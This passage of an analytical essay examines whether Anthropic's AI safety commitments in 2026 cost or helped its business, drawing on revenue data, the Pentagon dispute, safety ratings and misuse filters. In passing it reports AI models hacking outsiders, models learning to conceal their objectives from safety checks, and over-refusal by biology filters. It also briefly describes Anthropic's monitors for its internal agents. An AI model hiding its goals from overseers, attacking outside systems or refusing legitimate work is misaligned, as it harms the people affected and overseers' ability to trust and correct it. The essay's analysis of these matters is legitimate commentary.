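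The critics accept that profit and safety sometimes align, since even a strict profit-maximiser would pay for research that makes its models more reliable. They see a conflict over outside rules and over precautions that customers do not value. They therefore expect Anthropic to keep publishing alignment research while resisting or reshaping laws that would bind it.

This objection is easier to refute with evidence than the others, because it denies that safety and competitiveness can coexist at all. A single company that knowingly gave up large profits for safety, kept its funding and stayed at the frontier would refute its strict form.

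In its dispute with the US Department of Defense, Anthropic may have put its limits on Claude's use ahead of revenue. According to Dubach, the department wanted to renegotiate terms that barred it from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a "supply-chain risk". On March 26, 2026, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, holding that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. A company that cared only about revenue would have been tempted to give way, since the government is a large customer and can do a company serious harm. But Anthropic's staff and some of its customers may have admired the refusal. The contract was also small compared with Anthropic's other business, so the episode shows little about what the company would do if its funding were at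 stake.

Dubach reaches a milder conclusion. He splits Anthropic's founding idea into the claim that a safety-minded company must stay at the frontier and the claim that its example will lead rivals to take more precautions. The first part is "doing fine", he writes, but the second is in trouble. The faster Anthropic builds, the more its case for safety depends on other companies copying its precautions, since it is not slowing down itself, but those companies have less incentive to copy a rival that is taking their contracts.

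Here Dubach contradicts Amodei, who thinks the leading company has the most influence on its rivals. Both could be partly right if rivals that lose contracts copy only the safety measures that help them sell.

Dubach set out three possible futures for Anthropic in May 2026. In one, rivals adopt its practices and it earns a lasting safety premium. In another, models become interchangeable, margins fall and frontier AI stops being profitable. In the third, which he thought most likely, safety is a self-imposed handicap and Anthropic loses ground to less constrained developers, including xAI, a more permissive OpenAI and the leading Chinese laboratories. He told investors that Anthropic's reputation for safety was a constraint rather than a durable advantage, because it brought lawsuits, slowed some products and reduced the number of customers the company could serve.

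Anthropic has since grown faster than Dubach expected. He relied on a projection that it would earn $26 billion in 2026, but it recognised about $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months alone, overtaking OpenAI. The constraints he describes may be real, but so far they have not kept Anthropic from leading. This supports Amodei's existence claim more than his demand claim, since Anthropic may have grown this fast despite its precautions.

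Karpf worries about who would enforce the commitments. Amodei has promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's engineers earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators paid well by Anthropic's own backers are hardly independent. He likens the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

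The point about pay is good and would apply to any industry whose inspectors can multiply their salaries by going to work for the companies they inspect. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the AI industry to regulate itself is weaker. In the same essay, he complains that Amodei wants the government to impose Anthropic's own testing practices on everyone, which, if true, is self-serving but not self-regulation.

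### Nathan Calvin's list

The most detailed criticism came in October 2026 from Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at Encode AI. Politico had just published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and Calvin wrote on October 19 that the company's response to the complaints was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. To show what kind of company he thought Anthropic had become, he listed nine things it had done in about a year. As Mowshowitz reproduces them, they are, in substance:

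1. Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips.
2. It made deals for $500 billion of computing capacity.
3. It reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It spends heavily on computing power to speed up its own AI research.
5. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped its promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk.
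6. It was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside such a policy, with no binding rules for models used inside the company.
7. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later retreated from.
8. It made its remark about safety "from second place" after the White House announced a set of AI accords.
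9. It gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

Amodei accepted fault on some of these items and answered with his own list of costly decisions. The chips, computing deals and automated research that Calvin cites show that Anthropic is moving fast, but Amodei's stated strategy requires a place at the frontier, so they count against Anthropic only if that strategy is wrong. A dropped promise to stop is more damaging, because we would expect it if safety arrangements survive only while they require little sacrifice.

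The draft bill troubled people who had otherwise defended the company. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a laboratory that had long been seen as the promoter of safety and was now on the defensive. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. Calvin objected that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be instructed to weigh the harm of leaving it on sale. He also thought the draft would probably make a blocking order harder to get than it is under existing law.

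Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill damages Anthropic's whole theory. For years the company had said that leading in AI would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to press for adequate rules. Now that it had that influence, Hashim writes, it was offering a bill weaker than one already before Congress, and its business interests seemed to be winning. But he also suggests that Anthropic, which the executive branch had recently targeted, may have wanted courts to protect it from officials who might abuse a power to block its models. That would still be self-protection, but it has little to do with investors' demand for growth.

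Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company supports overriding state law only in return for a very strong national standard, and that it would revise the language. He defended a meaningful burden of proof as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, took the risk of abuse seriously but was not persuaded. He argued that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to withdraw a model first and argue about it afterwards. He thought Anthropic must know this and had put its business first.

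### Where the readings part

Amodei, the sceptics and the critics disagree about five matters of fact:

1. Why do customers buy Claude? If they choose it for performance and convenience, the demand claim fails, however much safety research Anthropic does.
2. What has safety cost Anthropic? If the cost was small, only the weak existence claim stands. If it was large, the argument that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier is in trouble.
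3. What have rivals copied, and did they copy it because of Anthropic? Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices spread with how fast capabilities do, and in May he thought capabilities were winning.
4. What has growth done to Anthropic's own commitments? Critics expect the company to weaken a commitment when it becomes expensive, while Amodei says changes reflect a need for flexibility.
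5. Has Anthropic used its wealth and standing to bring binding rules closer, or to soften them?

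## Why customers buy from Anthropic

If safety helped cause Anthropic's commercial success, some customers must have chosen Claude, or paid more for it, because of how carefully Anthropic behaves. Total revenue doesn't show whether they did. Better evidence comes from who the customers are, and from periods when either Anthropic's reputation or its products changed faster than the other. Both happened in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use of Claude, and the US government blacklisted it. In the summer, its growth slowed amid complaints about its models.

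### Who pays, and for what

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a fairly small number of companies that use Claude heavily, especially to write software. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's prospectus on users of Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations. Those who did not use Claude Code spent an average of under $75 a month, while the heaviest 5% of those who did spent roughly 20 times as much, close to $1,500 a month each.

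Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each. Revenue was even more concentrated in 2025, when two customers made up 12% each, according to QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet drawing on Reuters reporting. The draft prospectus did not name the two, but some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both popular coding tools.

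If the guess is right, it would explain a good deal about why people buy Claude. Both tools also offer models from OpenAI and Google, so a programmer can switch from Claude by picking another model from a menu. The programmer probably chooses based on how well the model writes code and how much of a monthly allowance it uses. The tools' payments to Anthropic would then reflect thousands of small judgments about quality and price, and Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk would have little influence on them.

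Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company that already rents servers from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill and rely on many of the contracts and security checks it already has. This convenience would help any supplier on the marketplace. Buying this way also makes it easier to leave Anthropic, because the marketplaces sell other companies' models too. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no commitment beyond the current year, as Fried notes, so they can cut their spending as soon as they find something better.

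Some customers clearly did not choose Anthropic for its safeguards. Customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue, or about $2 billion over nine months. Some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of queries and trains another model on the answers.

Analysts who explain Anthropic's lead tend to mention its choice of market. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI "thanks largely to its early focus on enterprise customers". The Amodeis would say this supports their case, since they think businesses care more about trust than consumers do, but a company indifferent to safety could have made the same choice.

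### Payments data and surveys

The most useful outside figures come from Ramp, a business payments company that can see what more than 85,000 US businesses spend on AI. Start-ups and technology firms make up a larger share of its customers than of the economy as a whole. SaaStr reports that 43.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic in September 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Since 55.9% paid for any AI, at least half of the firms paying either company must have paid both. Anthropic's lead in spending was much larger, and in one week of October it received 60.5% of what these businesses spent on tokens.

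Payments data show what firms buy but not why. Several organisations ask firms for their reasons, but the answers need careful interpretation. Menlo Ventures, which runs one of the surveys of corporate AI buyers, has invested in Anthropic and so has a financial interest in results that favour it, though this alone does not make its numbers wrong.

A survey that counts each firm once also mostly records the opinions of firms that hardly affect Anthropic's revenue, because spending is so concentrated. Ramp found that 1% of firms account for 80% of what its customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Firms in the top 1% typically spent $9,568 per employee on AI in September, while the median firm spent $15.70. If 90 of 100 surveyed firms chose Claude because they trust Anthropic, and the one that spends 600 times as much per employee chose it for its coding, the survey would show trust as the main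 reason even though most of the revenue came from the firm that wanted coding.

A questionnaire that offers "security and safety" as a single answer cannot distinguish buyers who worry about leaked customer records from those who worry about biological weapons. Nearly every company has the first worry, so a high score for that answer is weak evidence of the second.

### The kinds of safety that buyers ask for

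When a purchasing department asks whether an AI product is safe, it usually wants to know whether the supplier will keep its data private, whether an attacker could get in through the product, and whether the product makes things up. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* names reliability, security and business value as the difficulties that keep companies from adopting AI. The Salesforce customers who asked for closer ties with Anthropic also did so because they thought its model was more secure.

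Anthropic also uses "safety" to mean protection against catastrophe, which customers have much less reason to pay for because everyone benefits from it whether they pay or not.

The two kinds of safety overlap, and the overlap is probably growing. An agent that can edit a company's software and run commands on its computers can do real damage if it misunderstands its instructions, hides its mistakes or obeys a malicious instruction planted in a document. Research on making models do what their developers intend is useful to the company that uses the agent, and may also help with the larger danger. This is the best argument for the demand claim. Kate Jensen's remark that customers choose Claude because it does what they ask fits this argument well.

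But some of what Anthropic calls safety does little for the typical business customer, such as filters that refuse certain questions about biology, limits on who may use the strongest model, and promises to slow down. These are also the precautions that a profit-seeking company is most likely to skip.

### The Pentagon dispute

The US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, first used Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited the department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

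Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) uses a later court opinion to describe what followed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

Anthropic defended its limits by arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance at home would violate fundamental rights. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* quotes a statement in which Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over how the military operates.

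The government's response went beyond cancelling a contract. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three steps that Hegseth and President Trump took on February 27 and March 3. They designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the government to shut out a supplier on national security grounds. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. On March 6, the department's chief information officer gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Claude.

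Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | San Francisco district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | One designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | The other designation, under a 2018 procurement law |
| Early ruling | Judge Lin suspended the measures on March 26 | Three judges refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
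| Main ruling | For Anthropic, on August 27 | For the government, by two votes to one, on September 25 |
| Position in late November | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. After the government had submitted its full justification for the measures, she wrote that "the record is slim". The Washington judges rejected the retaliation claim. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to exclude a supplier that would not allow these uses, and took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

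Anthropic petitioned the full Washington court on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20. For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

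### What the dispute did to sales

The types of direct loss are clear. In April, the appeals judges noted that the department had ended its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on department work, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In September, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

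The size of the losses is harder to establish. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Even $2 billion would have been about 6% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year. But Anthropic was suing over the damage when it gave this estimate, so it had reason to make it large. The April judges saw much less harm, describing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Much of the loss may also be sales that never took place, which accounts don't record.

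Anthropic's total sales show no sign of serious damage. Its run rate more than tripled between February, before the ultimatum, and late May. A supporter of the demand claim could even argue that customers rewarded the refusal, because growth was faster in the two months after the ultimatum than in the weeks before it.

But those months were unusual for other reasons. SaaStr describes a wave of "token-maxing" in the spring, led by start-ups and technology firms, in which companies ran as much work as they could through AI models. Coding agents make this easy, and Anthropic sold some of the best, so the wave would have raised its sales whatever it had told Hegseth.

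Even a large surge of people paying for Claude because they admired the stand could account for only a small part of Anthropic's growth. Subscriptions of all kinds, including those that companies buy for their office staff, made up 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The publicity also did not turn Claude into a leading consumer product. In June, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott acknowledged Claude's solid base among businesses but called it "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

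The dispute is still the closest thing to a natural experiment on the demand claim, since Anthropic took a costly public stand while selling much the same product as before. But the refusal, the ban and months of free publicity all arrived together, and they would have pushed sales in different directions. A bank might have bought more because it admired Anthropic's firmness while a defence contractor cancelled its account out of fear, and total sales would show only the net effect. To separate these effects, one would want to compare customers that hold defence contracts with similar customers that do not, and Anthropic's new business with OpenAI's week by week.

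The comparison would still provide little evidence of how people view catastrophic risk. Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability and its limit on surveillance on grounds of civil liberties. People can approve of both limits without having an opinion on biological safeguards or on models that deceive their developers.

The dispute does show that a precaution can look like a defect to the buyer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, complains of the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps a say over which lawful military uses to allow. A hospital or a power company could have the same worry about a supplier that decides what its product will refuse to do. Anthropic's willingness to say no reassures some buyers and gives others a reason to keep a second supplier.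 The majority in Washington treated safety limits as a threat to reliability, the quality that business customers are supposed to be paying Anthropic for.

The outcome supports the claim that AI safety and competitiveness can coexist. Anthropic lost a prestigious customer and was officially labeled a danger to national security, then completed a record listing in the same year.

### The slowdown in the third quarter

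Anthropic's revenue grew by $6.8 billion from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by $5.4 billion from the second to the third. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that sales barely grew between July and September. SaaStr, using the amended prospectus, put growth in August and September at 3% or 4% a month. That would be very fast for most companies, but it was a slowdown for Anthropic, whose run rate had risen by more than a third between late May and the end of July.

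Falling prices explain a good part of the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth. Cheaper models and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million, and Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. If prices had held and usage had stayed the same, revenue would have grown by $6 billion in the third quarter, still less than in the second. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, also mainly blames the falling price of top models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs customers about 40% less per task than Claude Opus 5 did, so a customer who switches must run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before.

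Summer holidays explain less of the shortfall. SaaStr calculates that an August lull would have had to be about two and a half times as costly as the usual December one to account for all of it.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the quarter relative to OpenAI and others because its models had become less useful by comparison. In his account, people disliked three successive Opus models (4.7, 4.8 and 5), while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions problems with Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, over data retention (how long a supplier keeps what its customers send to the model). This is one well-informed writer's judgment, and he does not try to measure each cause, but he writes about safety constantly and had no obvious reason to play it down.

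The complaint about data retention complicates the claim that safety attracts customers. A developer that keeps customers' messages for longer is more likely to discover that somebody has been using its model to plan an attack. But a law firm or a hospital may have promised its own clients that nobody will keep their data at all. When these aims conflict, a measure meant to prevent catastrophe can make the product less safe by purchasing departments' standards, and buyers who want privacy will count it against the supplier.

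Biology provides a similar example. Dario Amodei says rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic. If so, they must expect some customers to respond, and laboratories and drug companies could reasonably prefer a model that answers more of their questions. But Amodei has an interest in showing that Anthropic loses business by being cautious, so his word alone is not conclusive.

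OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face over the summer. In September the share of Ramp's businesses that paid OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points, against 0.25 for Anthropic. This suggests that not many buyers strongly prefer the more careful supplier, since one would expect some of them to have moved to Anthropic after the attack.

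This evidence is only suggestive. Large companies take months to change suppliers, and Anthropic had had to explain its own incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, which made the contrast between the two companies less sharp. OpenAI also started from a smaller base of business customers. Even so, there is little sign in these figures that buyers punished OpenAI or rewarded Anthropic.

Growth picked up again in October, when Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion. A reputation for safety takes years to build and does not weaken and recover between August and October. Prices and the relative quality of models can change that quickly, so they are the more likely causes of the slowdown and the recovery.

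A reputation for safety could still affect demand by determining which suppliers a large company considers, even if the company then chooses among them on quality and price. Safety would then matter a great deal without showing up in monthly sales. This is plausible, and it fits what Anthropic's sales staff and partners describe. But many firms pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so OpenAI is evidently safe enough for them to consider too. A condition that all the leading suppliers meet cannot explain why one of them is ahead, although it could still give each of them a reason to keep meeting it.

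### Safety in the prospectus

A company selling shares has an incentive to describe its advantages, and Anthropic presents safety as part of its identity. The cover of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the company's legal form as "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. But this statement is about the company's governance and does not estimate how many sales the commitment brings in.

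Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, concludes that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He reports that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having its models do more and more of the work of building their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If he is right, Anthropic's management believes it will keep its customers mainly by having better models. It may also believe in a safety premium, but it does not appear to be counting on one.

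The prospectus is much more specific about how safety could hurt the business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that the company's stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Some of this had already happened in the spring. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic thinks the Pentagon dispute might cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might put off buying Claude, decide against it or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

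These warnings show that Anthropic sees a way its reputation could drive customers away, which simpler versions of the demand claim leave out. But lawyers list every danger they can think of, partly to protect the company if shareholders sue, so the warnings are not evidence that safety costs Anthropic more than it brings in.

The part of safety that customers most plausibly pay for is a model they can trust to do what they ask. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". If companies buy Claude partly because they trust it, Anthropic's sales depend on its being able to check that Claude does what they ask.

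Anthropic's stock market listing is not clear evidence that investors value safety. When the company first filed for a listing in June, SAN argued that a premium valuation would indicate that "the market prefers safety over speed". The shares did sell above the proposed range, and they rose on their first day of trading. But a share price reflects expected profits from every source, so an investor who thought Anthropic's precautions were a waste of money could still have bought the shares because of Claude Code. The change in the share price on the day Anthropic announces an expensive precaution would be better evidence, provided that no other news about the company came out at the same time.

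## What safety has cost Anthropic

For Anthropic's success to support the claim that safety and competitiveness can coexist, the company must have achieved a good deal of safety at a noticeable cost to its business. In his November essay, Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can roughly estimate what some of those decisions cost, and most of the estimates are small.

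### How much Anthropic spends

Accounting rules do not require a company to report safety research separately from its other research, so the best figure comes from a voluntary disclosure. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for AI companies to track in public: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic also disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for research and development between July 13 and 20, and research driven by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

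The 6% covers a single week, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. It also leaves out the computing power used to serve customers, which includes running misuse filters. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure total effort. For example, a researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's mistakes is paid a full salary but uses almost no computing power.

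For comparison, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune later reported that the team never received anything close to that. Anthropic's 6% is a smaller share, but Anthropic says it actually used that computing power.

Some safety work takes very few resources. Anthropic monitors what its own AI agents do inside the company, and IT之家 reports that in August an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of the most serious. This may be a sensible design, but Anthropic doesn't give up much by having people read only 50 transcripts a week.

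There is no comparable figure for staff. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked companies how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research. Anthropic named its teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and testing for dangerous abilities, but gave no numbers. OpenAI also named its teams without giving numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+".

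Anthropic has not run short of money, whatever it spends on safety. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion, before the listing added $81 billion.

### What outside graders think

The same institute publishes the best-known rating of AI companies' safety practices, the *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2026), its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, under 37 headings in six areas. Five of the companies, including Anthropic, also filled in a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighing the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

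| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 4.3) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

Anthropic got its best grade for publishing information, one of the cheaper things a company can do for safety. It got its worst for preparing for systems that might escape human control, the danger that led its founders to start the company, and it did no better there than OpenAI.

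The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot check what companies say about themselves, and has difficulty telling a secretive company from a careless one. For example, it cannot assess what a company spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. The grades therefore favour openness, which probably helped Anthropic, so part of its lead may reflect how much it publishes rather than how careful it is. The index also builds in some contested opinions. One heading covers whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, where Nathan Calvin works.

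SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only companies' published safety policies, based on how well they identify risks, turn them into measurable limits, set out what the company will do about them, and assign responsibility. The Future of Life Institute borrowed these criteria for its "safety frameworks" grade, on which Anthropic led narrowly with a B-. Such ratings can show that Anthropic has written a better policy than its rivals, but Anthropic gives up nothing until the policy prevents it from doing something it wants to do.

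Some critics think such comparisons overlook the main problem. On November 18, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement objecting that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes control, "yet races to build it first". More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed it by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). On this view, even a large safety budget would be too small if the company created danger faster than it reduced it. The July compute figures give the critics some support, since AI-driven research used twice as much computing power as safety did.

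Anthropic probably does somewhat more for safety than its main rivals, but outside experts still think it does far too little.

### Whether training a model to behave makes it weaker

Anthropic's researchers tested early on whether making language models safer also made them less capable. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues gave models a long prompt that showed an assistant being helpful, honest and harmless, then tested their other abilities. Small models did somewhat worse with the prompt, while large ones lost little or nothing. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues trained models on people's judgments about which answers were better. The small models did worse across a range of tests, but the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion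 parameters, did as well as before or better.

These results gave Anthropic good reason to think that safety and usefulness would go together, but later work is less encouraging. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2023) showed that models can forget skills during this kind of training, and examined ways to limit the loss. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that models trained to reason step by step solved fewer reasoning problems after they were also trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers can reduce such losses with better methods, and Claude's popularity suggests that Anthropic has done so.

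The early papers measured only changes in a model's test scores. They could not measure the cost of holding back a finished model, refusing a customer or starting a training run late, and most of Amodei's examples are of that kind.

### The Claude that Anthropic did not release in 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Anthropic already had its first version of Claude but was keeping it for research.

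Holding back its chatbot may have been Anthropic's most expensive precaution, or it may have cost very little. If the first good chatbot was bound to win the public, Anthropic gave up a business that, judging by OpenAI's sales, is now worth many billions of dollars a year. But OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular, and a small company with little computing power might have failed to keep such a service running. A critic could add that Anthropic benefited from the decision, because missing the consumer market left it to concentrate on businesses, where its growth came from.

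The episode also happened before Anthropic had much revenue or any public shareholders. It is good evidence of the founders' intentions in 2022, but weaker evidence of what a listed company would do with a product its shareholders were waiting for.

### Filters that stop misuse

Anthropic has published unusually precise figures on how its misuse filters affect Claude. The filters, which the company calls constitutional classifiers, are smaller AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block exchanges that look dangerous. The version it described in January 2025 raised the computing power needed to serve a request by 23.7% and caused Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

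An overhead of 23.7% is large for a company short of chips. If Anthropic had run those filters on everything it served, the same hardware would have handled about 19% fewer requests (1/1.237 ≈ 0.81). Anthropic's researchers then found a design that uses less compute. A light check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one, and part of the checking uses signals that Claude already computes as it writes. In January 2026 the company put the added compute at about 1% and the extra refusals at 0.05%.

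This is the best evidence that the cost of safety falls with research, though the work took some researchers' time and Anthropic had to bear the overhead of the early version. It also makes the filters weak evidence that Anthropic now gives up profit for safety, since a company that cared only about profit might well pay 1% more for computing to avoid headlines about a poisoner who used its product.

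A low average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for a few customers. Suppose one conversation in 500 is about professional biology, and all the refusals added by safety filters fall on those conversations. If the filters block 0.05% of all conversations, they block a quarter of the biology ones.

### Biology

Dario Amodei put strict biological safeguards second in the list he posted on X in October 2026, in reply to Nathan Calvin. In the post, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei explains that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with biological tasks, and had caught and blocked possible attempts to use them for weapons. Mowshowitz, who usually wants more caution from AI companies, calls the filtering "crazy aggressive".

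Most of the people these filters block are honest. A scientist who studies how a virus infects cells needs some of the same knowledge as a person who wants to make the virus more harmful, so a filter cannot easily distinguish their requests. Anthropic gives approved life scientists a less restricted model, but approval takes time, and a laboratory can buy from another company instead.

Anthropic has not published an estimate of these lost sales. They are probably a small share of total sales, because most of its revenue comes from software work. If drug companies and laboratories would otherwise have supplied 5% of sales, and the filters drove away a fifth of those sales, Anthropic would have lost 1% of its sales. A company also has selfish reasons to avoid helping with a biological attack, since the resulting lawsuits and regulation could destroy it. Even so, the complaint that the filters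 go too far suggests that Anthropic has accepted more inconvenience than its own interest required.

### Mythos

Anthropic had the first of its Mythos models in February 2026. In April it announced that it would not release the model to the public because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software first. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of unknown flaws, in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote programs to exploit them for as little as $50 a run. In June Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that pass some risky requests to a weaker model. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, so not all of the sales Anthropic lost that summer were lost by its own choice.

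Anthropic delayed general access to its best model for about four months, while its sales were growing extremely fast. Judging by its run rates, it took in roughly $8 billion in March, April and May. If general access would have raised sales by a tenth, the delay cost about $800 million, or about 2% of revenue for the first nine months of the year. The true cost could be much lower, because Anthropic has at times struggled to get enough chips and might not have been able to serve a large, expensive model to everyone.

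The restriction probably did some good. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) credits defenders using Claude with finding more than 33,000 serious flaws before attackers could exploit them. Fixing flaws is harder than finding them, however. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had passed to the software's maintainers.

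Critics have other explanations for the restriction. It brought Anthropic enormous publicity, gave large companies a reason to become its partners, and let its staff use a model that competitors could not buy. The research group Epoch AI concluded in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The lead in exploitation supports a cautious release, because attackers need to exploit flaws. Publicity may have offset part of the cost of the delay, but Anthropic had close rivals and could not have known in February that it would be able to afford the delay so easily.

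### Customers under Chinese control

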